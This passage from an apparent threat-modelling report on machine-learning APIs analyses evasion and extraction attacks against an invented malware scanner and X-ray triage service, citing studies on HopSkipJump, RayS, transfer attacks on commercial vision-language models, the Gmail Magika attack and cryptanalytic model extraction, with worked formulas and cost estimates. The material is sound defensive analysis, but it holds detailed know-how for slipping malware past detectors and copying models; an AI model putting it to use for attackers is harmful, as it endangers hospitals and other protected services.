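The second case study is the source of the 100 crafted phishing pages that the NIST taxonomy mentions. In July 2022 the commercial detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages, and two of the researchers checked these by eye until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Restyling the company's name was the most common trick (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). On 16 pages the attacker had left the name out. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers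 probably didn't compute gradients, but concede that only the attackers could confirm this.

The third case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability, and ties went to whoever used the fewest queries. Four teams achieved a perfect result.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
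|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. But they were two security scientists who submitted on the last day, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The fourth-place team seems to have automated its attack, which used many queries but probably little human effort. Nobody recorded the hours worked, so this comparison is rough. At a tenth of a cent per query, a real attacker would spend about $10 on 9,982 queries to save a week of skilled work. A requirement that limits the adversary only by number of queries can therefore exclude the cheapest attack and include one that nobody would choose.

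An appendix describes a 2020 malware competition that is closer to the scanner. Contestants had to get 50 malicious Windows programs past several detectors while keeping the programs working. The winning defence stopped 77% of the programs submitted against it. The winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector, including the winning defence, by hiding each one inside another program. So F1 shouldn't restrict the attack method, because a tester who tries only mathematically optimised changes would miss the attack that worked here.

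The paper also records a 2022 Twitter exchange about this disagreement. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern takes more resources than optimising an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them "at scale". Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that such work still helps to make attacks harder and to show which designs are especially weak. Apruzzese and colleagues think both are right, because Berlin is talking about mass attacks and researchers usually study subtle ones.

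Which of these attackers matters depends on how much one success is worth. A spam post earns almost nothing, so spammers must post many, and that volume makes them detectable. An extortionist may make millions from one ransomware program that reaches one hospital, so it is worth preparing a single file and using it once. Berlin's analysts would have nothing to recognise until the damage was done. F1 therefore describes a patient attacker with one program, even though mass attacks are surely more common.

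### When an attack is too unlikely to plan for

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for models hardened against adversarial examples. It defines risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and considers the probability close to zero for most attacks because attackers have easier options. Someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. A malware author can, without using machine learning, buy an off-the-shelf "packer" that disguises a program's contents. Someone who wants to steal a model can often build one with similar effort, although the distillation campaigns of 2026, in which developers trained models on a competitor's outputs, suggest that some find copying worthwhile.

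Raff and colleagues also work out when a hardened model would pay for itself. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the hardened model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing, the two models break even at

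z = A × p.

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

z = A × kp / (1 − p + kp).

For the scanner, the amount of accuracy worth giving up depends heavily on k. Suppose 100 of the 3.65 billion files it receives each year are serious attacks, and its accuracy is close to 100%. If k is 1, the owner should give up no more than three millionths of a percentage point of accuracy. If an ordinary error costs $10 (a late referral letter) and a successful attack costs $10 million, then k is a million and the limit rises to about 2.7 percentage points. The owner couldn't use that whole allowance, because F1 permits only one false alarm per 10,000 harmless files. But the calculation shows why an argument that holds for most companies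 may fail for a safety-critical service. Both p and k are guesses, and changing k from one defensible-sounding value to another changes the limit by a factor of nearly a million.

Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model, and as impractical when it requires full knowledge. They consider extraction without full knowledge possible but solvable by other means. These ratings are their judgement for an average company, not measurements. They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that several had taken place only in a laboratory or would have been no use to any plausible attacker. In one of the exceptions, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have prevented this with better identity checks rather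 than a better model, but the fraud shows that attackers will target a model if the reward is large enough.

They recommend early attention to hardened models for governments and their suppliers, for targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models others build into their products. They leave out hospitals, arguing that criminals currently find ransomware easier and more profitable than adversarial examples. That reasoning supports a relaxed view of the X-ray service but not of the scanner, because the scanner protects the hospital from ransomware.

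A narrower dispute concerns network intrusion detection systems, which watch a network's traffic and alert its staff to attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders can't improve an attack by querying such a system, because they see neither its scores nor its decisions. They can alter traffic at random, which works inconsistently, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that the attack transfers. The altered traffic must still do its harm, and the change must survive conversion into features. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining made attacks less effective even without adversarial examples in the training data.

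However, Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues as an exemplary attack on a system that hides its answers. The attacker changes live traffic without knowing which packets will follow. Hiding the answers therefore prevents one family of attacks but leaves others. Whether the answers are hidden also depends on the installation rather than the product. If a vendor sells the same detector to anyone, an attacker can install a copy and watch its alerts. The scanner's owner can't claim that its answers are hidden, since anyone can see them for a tenth of a cent.

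### The case for planning for the worst

Many security researchers would assume by default that the attacker has full knowledge. An owner who picks a likely attacker is making a forecast that the attacker can respond to. Raff and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect adversarial examples to eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, so they want companies to include hardened models in their long-term plans.

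The shortage of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, "evasion" matched two of its more than 1,600 reports and "adversarial machine learning" matched six. But a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake. If ransomware gets past the scanner, the hospital sees an infection and may never learn whether someone tuned the file against the scanner or just got lucky. The phishing study sampled only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so an attack good enough to produce a confident "harmless" would never have reached the analysts. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but discarded the answers, which centred on 50 out of 100, as uninformative.

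Secrecy is also fragile, because employees leave, documentation spreads, and the owner may not find out that a secret has leaked. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition company whose misconfigured web service let anyone obtain its code and training data. A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues argued that it is reasonable to rely on the attacker having only query access, but not on a defence that works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction, but maintained that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having if such attackers are the likely ones.

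The two approaches are compatible if they are used to answer different questions. A few weeks after arguing that evasion of intrusion detectors was impractical, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 model configurations against an attacker who knows everything about the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls this attacker "highly unrealistic" but uses it because a design that withstands it should do even better against a weaker one. However, a model that fails against this attacker may still be safe from everyone who could plausibly attack it.

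An attacker with perfect knowledge but a narrow choice of methods is not a worst case, so a requirement that assumes one can be easier to meet than it looks. The attacker in the experiments knows everything but uses only three gradient-based methods, while the winners of the 2020 malware competition knew much less and used no gradients.

For an API, it seems best to assume that the attacker knows a lot but has only realistic access and budget. The owner can't take knowledge back once it has leaked, and usually can't tell whether it has. Access and budget depend on prices, contracts and limits that the owner sets and can monitor. The weights are the only knowledge the attacker lacks under F1, because ordinary computer security protects them like any other valuable file. That reason no longer applies if the owner ships a version of the scanner that runs on hospital computers. Raff and colleagues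 describe how researchers took apart a Cylance antivirus product that home users could install, found text that made files look trustworthy, and added it to malicious files.

### Whether AI agents have made skill cheap

Much of the argument for realistic adversaries depends on what skilled work costs. A capable AI agent might replace labour such as Berlin's expensive engineering and the weeks that competition teams may have spent. The studies above can't show whether agents have already done so. The competitions took place in 2020 and 2021 and the survey in 2023, while Raff and colleagues relied on judgement and did not estimate the cost of an attack by an agent. An owner shouldn't treat these studies' conclusions about cost as measurements of what an attack costs in 2026.

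The owner can at least work out how much automating the work would matter. Of the $10,000 in F1, queries cost $1,000 and 100 accounts at $2 each cost $200. If the rest goes on labour at $800 a day, it pays for 11 days of an expert's time, about what the solo contestant needed in 2021. If an agent did the same work for a tenth of the price, the money would pay for 110 days' worth. The requirement's wording would not change, but the attacker it describes would be much more capable. A budget in dollars accounts for this better than one in days of work, provided the tester may use any tools an attacker could buy on the day of the test.

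Cheaper labour would loosen some limits on attackers more than others. An agent can write a thousand variants of a file overnight, but it can't supply a patient record for each X-ray or make a strange image less conspicuous to a radiologist. If elaborate attacks have become cheap, the owner of a malware scanner should worry before the owner of an X-ray classifier.

### The adversary behind each requirement

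The table gives the adversary for each of the six requirements and the fact about the service that decided the choice. Only X3 sets no limit on the adversary's money, because flooding a service with images is so cheap that a limit would exclude nobody. The last row describes a threat that the X-ray service's owner can leave out for now.

| Requirement | Attacker and goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Deciding fact |
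|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | An extortionist who wants a given ransomware program to pass as harmless | Features and defences; limited for training data; no weights | Labels and scores | 1,000,000 queries, 100 accounts, $10,000, 30 days | Sign-up is open, and one success can shut down a hospital |
| F2 | A rival who wants a more accurate product | Public malware collections, but not the training data | Labels and scores | 5,000,000 queries, 500 accounts, $20,000, 90 days | The rival could label files independently, so only the gain from querying counts |
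| F3 | An extortionist who wants a copy with the scanner's blind spots | As in F1 | As in F1 | As in F1 | The attacker can reuse or sell the copy later |
| X1 | A hospital employee who wants an urgent image ranked routine | Documentation and a model trained on public X-rays | Priority only; each image needs a patient record | 200 images, one account, $5,000, 90 days | Each failed attempt leaves a trace under the employee's login |
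| X2 | A hospital that helps a rival vendor copy the model | The hospital's own images and radiology reports | Priority only, for ordinary images | 55,000 images, one account, $100,000, one year | The reports are a simpler and better source of labels |
| X3 | An intruder who wants to delay another hospital's images | None needed about the model | One hospital's stolen login | Any number of queries at any cost, for one day | Flooding the service takes almost no skill |
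| Ruled out | An outsider who queries the X-ray service to copy the model or to find images it misjudges | Any | No login | Zero queries | Only contracted hospitals can send images. The threat returns if the owner opens a public demo or free trial, or if a stolen login could go unnoticed for more than a day |

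## Estimating how exposed the service is to evasion

Under F1 the attacker can spend $10,000, and under X1 the attacker can send 200 images. Whether that is enough depends on how the attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong. Published attacks fall into three families: transfer attacks, which need no answers from the API; score-based attacks, which need confidence values; and label-only attacks, which need only the final decision.

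### How the three families work

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example against a substitute model and then submits it to the target. The substitute can be a public model, a model the attacker trained on similar data, or a copy extracted through the API. Because the attacker has the substitute's weights, they can compute gradients and refine the input for weeks without querying the target. However, the finished input may not work on the target.

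Score-based attacks take their guidance from the target itself. Let s(x) be the score for the correct class. To learn how the score responds to input value i, the attacker raises that value by a small step h, lowers it by the same step, and compares the two scores:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change of one unit to value i alone. Repeating the calculation for every value gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which the attacker follows until the score drops far enough. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient at two queries per value would take 301,056 queries. Attackers therefore usually change many values at once in random directions and average the results.

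Random search doesn't need a gradient. Square Attack, published in 2020, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the new score is better for the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method suits convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters.

An attacker who sees only labels has to search at the decision boundary, where a small change to the input flips the label. The attacker starts with the bad input and another input that the model lets through, then tests points between them to find where the label changes. Boundary Attack (2017) takes small random steps from that point. It keeps a step if the new input is closer to the bad one and the model still lets it through.

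HopSkipJump (2020) replaces the random steps with an estimated direction. The attacker adds n small random changes r₁ to rₙ to the boundary point, one at a time, and records zᵢ = +1 if the model misjudges the result and −1 if it doesn't. The direction to move in is

δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ·rᵢ

Suppose an input has only two values and the model is wrong everywhere to the right of a vertical boundary. The attacker tries (0.9, 0.4), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.7, −0.7). The first and third land on the wrong side, so the z values are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and δ is (0.75, −0.075). From four yes-or-no answers, the attacker has found a direction that points almost straight away from the boundary, into the region where the model is wrong. The attacker takes a step that way, searches back towards the original input until the label flips, and repeats.

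### Query counts

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran five label-only attacks against the same image classifier. They reported the median number of queries needed to shrink the change to the image to a fixed size, measured as either its overall length or the largest change to any pixel value. A query was flagged if the classifier recognised it as the class the attacker was trying to escape.

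| Attack | Measure of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall length | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall length | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall length | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall length | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest pixel change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest pixel change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

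The 2023 counts cover attacks that date from 2017 to 2020, and later attacks do better. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) compared several attacks under the same query budget, counting each flagged query as two. On one network, the median change to the input was 2.24 with HopSkipJump and 1.21 with the newer CGBA. An owner who relies on the 2023 counts will probably overestimate how many queries an attack needs today.

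A query count also means little without the limit on how much the attack may change the input. Boundary Attack originally needed over 100,000 queries, compared with 4,555 in the table, probably in part because the limit used in the table is larger.

### Why pixel changes are often the wrong measure

All these counts measure how many queries it takes to make the change small. For a malicious file, the size of the change hardly matters, but the file still has to run. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, point out that one misplaced byte will most likely corrupt a program. They replace the usual formula x + δ with h(x; δ), where h is a set of edits that keep the program working and δ controls which edits to make and how far to take them. The edits include filling unused space in the file and adding sections that the program never uses.

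This restriction rules out some attacks and makes others easier. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump don't carry over directly, because a file halfway between ransomware and a harmless program usually doesn't run, whereas a blend of two photographs is still a photograph. But the attacker can add a lot of content. Demetrio and colleagues describe a search that adds pieces of harmless programs to malware and uses the detector's answers to choose among them. The search needed between 10 and 500 queries, compared with the tens of thousands they give as typical for earlier attacks, and added 700 KB on average.

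An attacker who alters a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, doesn't control the exact pixels the model receives, because distance, angle, light and the camera's processing all alter the image. The sticker therefore has to work across many views, and a change of one brightness level would be lost. But the sticker can be large and brightly coloured, as long as passers-by ignore it.

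Even uploaded images lose some detail, because a standard image file stores only 256 brightness levels per colour. The smallest possible change is therefore 1/255 of the range, much coarser than the steps most published attacks use. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, they could only get the median change down to 32/255, compared with the 8/255 that RayS reached on the laboratory model. The changes were noticeable, but the images still showed what the detector was supposed to catch.

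### How well attacks transfer

Laboratory tests of transfer often train the attacker's model and the target on the same data, which overstates the attacker's success. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks in which the two models could differ in three ways: the source of the training images, the architecture, and the balance between the two classes. The models either match or differ on each, which gives eight cases.

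The study used three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained 72 models, used each as a substitute against every model for the same task, and compared seven optimised attacks with six crude edits such as blurring or covering part of the image. This came to 12,960 tests.

Whether the substitute and the target shared an architecture mattered most. When they didn't, the optimised attacks did much worse and in many cases almost always failed. The crude edits, which don't depend on a substitute, beat the optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed.

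Class balance also affected evasion. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, attackers could easily disguise its members as the other class, but the reverse was very hard. If the scanner's training set contains far more harmless files than malicious ones, malware could therefore be the easier class to disguise.

The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions are mismatches, so the comparison shows that the choice of source can matter but not how much a mismatch hinders the attacker.

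Attacks also transferred better on harder tasks. Telling men from women was the hardest of the three, and the best attack on that task fooled nearly every target in four of the eight cases. A triage model that disagrees with radiologists fairly often may therefore be easier to attack than one with a nearly perfect record. But the tasks were toy problems, and the architectures were already old in 2023. The tests also used one substitute at a time, whereas a serious attacker would use several.

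More recent work has tested transfer to commercial models that answer questions about images. The attackers had access to open models but not to the weights of the commercial ones.

- *ADVEDM* (2025) used four open image encoders together as substitutes. The success of its two attacks fell by roughly 20% and 30% when they moved from targets that the attacker partly knew to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.
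- *SGHA-Attack* (2026) got Claude 3.5 to misdescribe 67% of altered images, but to give the description the attacker wanted for only 26%.
- *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used a single open substitute, ALBEF, and reported success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o.
- *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also used ALBEF. An existing attack succeeded on about 69% of image-and-caption pairs with two small GPT-4.1 models, but on 33% and 47% with two small GPT-5 models.

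The drop between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 might mean that the newer models are more robust, or that they have less in common with ALBEF, in which case a better substitute would recover some of the loss. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weakness of plain transfer against commercial models to the larger gap between substitute and target. Its tests on these models, including GPT-5.4, therefore combined several substitutes and randomly varied the inputs while crafting them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that newer models can still be fooled, with an altered picture of a panda that a GPT-5-series model, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog. Its examples are selected, so they give no success rate.

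Most of the published rates are for models that now have successors, and a wrong caption is not equivalent to a missed collapsed lung. The difference between 67% and 26% still matters when interpreting such results. If a service can give only two answers, any wrong answer to a malicious file is the one the attacker wants, so the kind of rate that produced the 67% figure is the better guide. Even 26% is far above the 5% that F1 allows.

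### A production malware pipeline

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about a system like the scanner. It studies Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Gmail first checks attachments for known signs of malware. Magika then helps decide which specialised scanner examines each file. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as another type, Gmail can send it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs, and the attacker then doesn't have to fool the malware detector itself.

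Gmail was using the Magika weights that Google had published, so the researchers could compute gradients directly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The attack finds which of these bytes most affect the answer, tries new values for them, keeps the best change, and repeats.

In a first test on 1,130 files, which did not have to work afterwards, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. When the researchers changed only bytes that would not break the file, such as those in comments, 13 bytes gave a 90% success rate across seven common formats, and more changes eventually raised it to 100%.

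These rates measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack once, with Google's permission, by sending a malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They also had to get past several rule-based checks. This one success shows that the attack was possible, but it isn't enough to estimate p.

They next tested how well Gmail could protect itself by keeping its own version of the model private. Retraining the model from a different random starting point limited an attacker with one substitute model to a 35% success rate when changing ten bytes. Attackers who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success rate. The same approach weakened three other defences: a different architecture, a secret choice of which bytes to read, and training that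 pushed the public and private models' gradients apart. Adversarial training worked only against small changes and reduced accuracy on ordinary files.

The defence that worked scrambles the 1,536 bytes before they reach the model. It splits them into blocks of 16 and applies one round of the AES cipher to each block, using a secret key. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs, but one round preserves enough of them for training. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Even when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models trained with other keys, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

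The drop from 90% to 20% can't all be attributed to the scrambling, because the attacker had the production weights in the first test but not in the second. The 35% for a privately retrained model is a fairer baseline, although that attacker had one substitute model and changed only ten bytes.

The defence also addresses only transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with a large budget could still search for attacks by querying the system directly. The invented scanner's owner sells that kind of access, so they can't rely on the 20% figure.

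### Why some queries cost more than others

Most research on evasion counts all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for bad content, because a flagged query can cost the attacker an account, while an unflagged one looks like ordinary use. They propose

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. By this measure the older attacks do badly, since at least half of their queries were flagged.

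An attacker can reduce the share of queries that are flagged by searching more cautiously. Suppose the boundary lies on a line divided into 10,000 steps. A binary search, which keeps halving the interval, finds it in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one step at a time may need thousands of queries, but only the last is flagged. The attacker can also move 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, go back 100 steps, and continue in single steps. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

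Applying this idea to RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but roughly doubled or tripled unflagged ones. On the commercial detector, the median number of flagged queries fell from 172 to 79. The tradeoff was much worse for HopSkipJump, where flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that this tradeoff is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making about 1,000 unflagged ones.

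Salmani and colleagues object that unflagged queries also take resources. They estimate that a user of the social network X can post 2,400 times a day but loses the account after five to ten violations. The cautious version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The attacker would lose about ten accounts to the flagged queries, but would need about 400 for the unflagged ones if they opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit.

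One attack method adjusts its search to the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an unflagged one. If a flagged query costs 100 times as much, the attacker tests a point 1/101 of the way along the remaining interval instead of the midpoint. The method also moves the random samples slightly towards the unflagged side and corrects the estimate for the shift. With a cost ratio of 1,000, these two adjustments roughly halved the size of the change to the input that HopSkipJump reached for the same total cost. An owner should therefore assume that attackers will adapt to any penalties the service imposes.

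### What one success against the scanner costs

For the scanner, the owner can add preparation to this cost and divide by the chance of success:

cost per success = (q·c + f·a + m) / p

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Queries in one campaign | 2,000 |
| c | Price of a query | $0.001 |
| f | Flagged queries in one campaign | 1,000 |
| a | Value of accounts lost per flagged query | $0.10 |
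| m | Preparation | $50 |
| p | Chance that a campaign succeeds | 0.5 |

The values are invented, although q and f are close to the HopSkipJump counts for images. If the service closes an account after 20 flagged files and a replacement costs $2, a is $0.10. The queries cost $2, the lost accounts $100 and the preparation $50, so one campaign costs $152. Half the campaigns succeed, so each success costs $304 on average.

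| Change to the estimate | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| None | $304 |
| Queries are free | $300 |
| Queries cost ten times as much | $340 |
| The attacker halves f by tripling q | $212 |
| The owner closes accounts after 100 flagged files (a = $0.02) | $144 |
| The owner never closes accounts (a = 0) | $104 |
| The owner closes accounts after one flagged file (a = $2) | $4,104 |
| Preparation takes an expert five days (m = $4,000) | $8,204 |

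Raising the query price tenfold would add only $36 to the cost of a successful attack, and it would annoy honest customers. Lost accounts make up about two thirds of the original estimate, so the owner should put more effort into finding the true value of a than into setting prices.

That value may be close to zero. Hospitals buy the scanner because people send them malware, so an honest hospital's account will regularly submit malicious files. A rule that closes accounts after 20 of them would soon cut off paying hospitals. Similarly, the commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked charged the same for every query because its customers were expected to send sexual images. Unless the scanner's owner can tell an attacker's flagged files from a hospital's, for instance by looking at a series of queries together, $104 is more realistic than $304.

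The cost of preparation is the other large uncertainty. Fifty dollars might pay for running an existing tool, but not for an expert to develop a new attack. In a transfer attack, nearly all the cost is in preparation. If training substitutes costs $1,000 and one attempt in five succeeds, each success costs about $5,000, and prices and account closures make little difference. The attacker can also reuse the substitutes for the next program, which lowers the cost per success.

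F1 allows an attacker who spends $10,000 a 5% chance of success. If the attacker can keep running campaigns until the money is gone, that limit corresponds to a cost of roughly $10,000 / 0.05 = $200,000 per success, more than 600 times the estimate. With F1's limit of 100 accounts, the attacker could run only two campaigns, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 75%.

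Account closures can't raise the cost enough, since even closing an account after its first flagged file brings it to only $4,104. To meet F1 with the other values unchanged, p would have to fall from 50% to below 0.1%. On these figures, the scanner is so far from meeting F1 that the owner can tell it fails without precise inputs. If the estimate had been near $200,000, the uncertainty in p alone would have made it useless for deciding whether the scanner meets F1.

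### Why this search is impossible for the X-ray service

The X-ray service returns a priority and no score, so the attacker in X1 can't use score differences. The attacker also can't search along the boundary with only 200 images, because RayS took a median of 328 queries on photographs and HopSkipJump took 1,752. The cautious versions of these attacks reduce only the flagged queries and make more queries in total.

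Flagged queries are also far riskier for this attacker than for someone attacking the scanner, because the result they want to avoid, "urgent", sends the altered image to a radiologist within 30 minutes.

Access to the hospital's systems makes little difference to this. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. They calculated that an employee who knew even 30% of a week's record accesses would know about 24,700 of them, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. An owner can do the same calculation for any attack that assumes an insider by counting what that person could see or send in an ordinary week.

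Transfer attacks remain possible because the attacker doesn't need to search by querying the target. The attacker in X1 has a model trained on public X-rays and could prepare an image offline. The DUMB results suggest that this would often fail if the architectures differ, but X1 allows only a 1% chance of success over the whole campaign. If the attacker used all 200 images for independent attempts, each could have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success for the service to meet X1. An attack that transferred 5% of the time would exceed the 1% limit with its first image. The owner should therefore spend the testing budget on transfer from public chest X-ray models.

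## Estimating how exposed the model is to extraction

The best substitute model for a transfer attack would be a copy of the target, and a rival may also want a copy to sell. The effort needed to copy a model depends mainly on its type and on how closely the copy has to match it. The simplest models can be recovered exactly with a few hundred queries and basic algebra. With large models, attackers usually train an imitation instead.

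### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

An attacker who sees the score s can compute its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which equal w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights w and the bias b. A model with d features has d + 1 of these unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

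Suppose a model has two features, weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. The attacker doesn't know w or b and sends three inputs.

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the other two values gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The queries are suitable if none of the equations follows from the others. If the attacker had sent (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), they would have learned b and the sum of the weights from the log-odds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, but not the individual weights. Random inputs almost always avoid this problem.

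Tramèr and colleagues tried this in 2016 on models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which both offered machine learning over an API. Each copy gave the same answer as its original on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
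| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

BigML charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries at the time, depending on the subscription, so even the largest of these attacks would have cost about $0.40 to $20.

Decision trees need a different method, because their scores don't come from a formula that the attacker can invert. A tree tests the input's features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, and each leaf has its own confidence value, which identifies the leaf to the attacker. If changing one feature changes the score, the input has reached a different leaf, and the attacker can search for the exact feature value at which this happens. Repeating this search for each feature reveals the whole tree.

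Removing the scores makes these attacks slower but doesn't stop them. Tramèr and colleagues used labels alone to build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving. Even a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of a $1 attack to only $100.

The scanner accepts only files, so an attacker can't send it feature values directly. This offers limited protection because under F1 the attacker knows how the scanner computes its features. They can calculate the features of any file they own, send the file, and write down the resulting equation. If the scanner were a logistic regression with 10,000 features, an attacker could recover its weights with 10,001 sufficiently varied files, at a cost of $10.

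### Exact copies of neural networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The slope of its output changes wherever a unit switches on or off, and that change reveals the unit's weights.

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit and computes

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

The slopes in the two input directions are (0, 0) where the unit is off and (6, −3) where it is on. The attacker measures both, takes the difference, and learns that the incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker then moves along the line x₂ = 0 and finds the kink at x₁ = −0.25, so the constant is 0.5 if the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker still doesn't know the scale of the weights, but can build a working copy without it.

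Jagielski and colleagues used such kinks to attack networks with one hidden layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov made the method far more precise and applied it to networks with several layers. They copied a digit-reading network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. At the scanner's prices, the queries would have cost $3,000.

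A kink doesn't show on which side its unit is active, because max(0, u) and u + max(0, −u) are the same function. This became a problem in larger networks, where trying every combination of sides for a layer of 256 units might take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the active sides without trying every combination, and demonstrated it on a network with eight such layers and over a million parameters.

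Exact extraction no longer requires scores either. *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered nearly a million parameters from labels alone. It uses the shape of the decision boundary, which bends wherever a unit switches on or off.

These attacks don't show that every network behind an API can be copied exactly. Their targets were plain ReLU networks with at most about a million parameters, while ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier from 2015, has 25.6 million. The attacks also need very fine control over the inputs, because kinks in a large network lie close together and the attacker has to measure slopes over tiny steps. In the example above, a step of one millionth changes the output by at most 0.000006, which a score with four decimal places wouldn't show.

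Neither invented service lets an attacker change an input by a millionth. The scanner takes files, whose size is a whole number of bytes, and the X-ray service takes images with a fixed number of brightness levels. For a neural network behind a feature extractor, exact recovery currently seems to work only in laboratory conditions.

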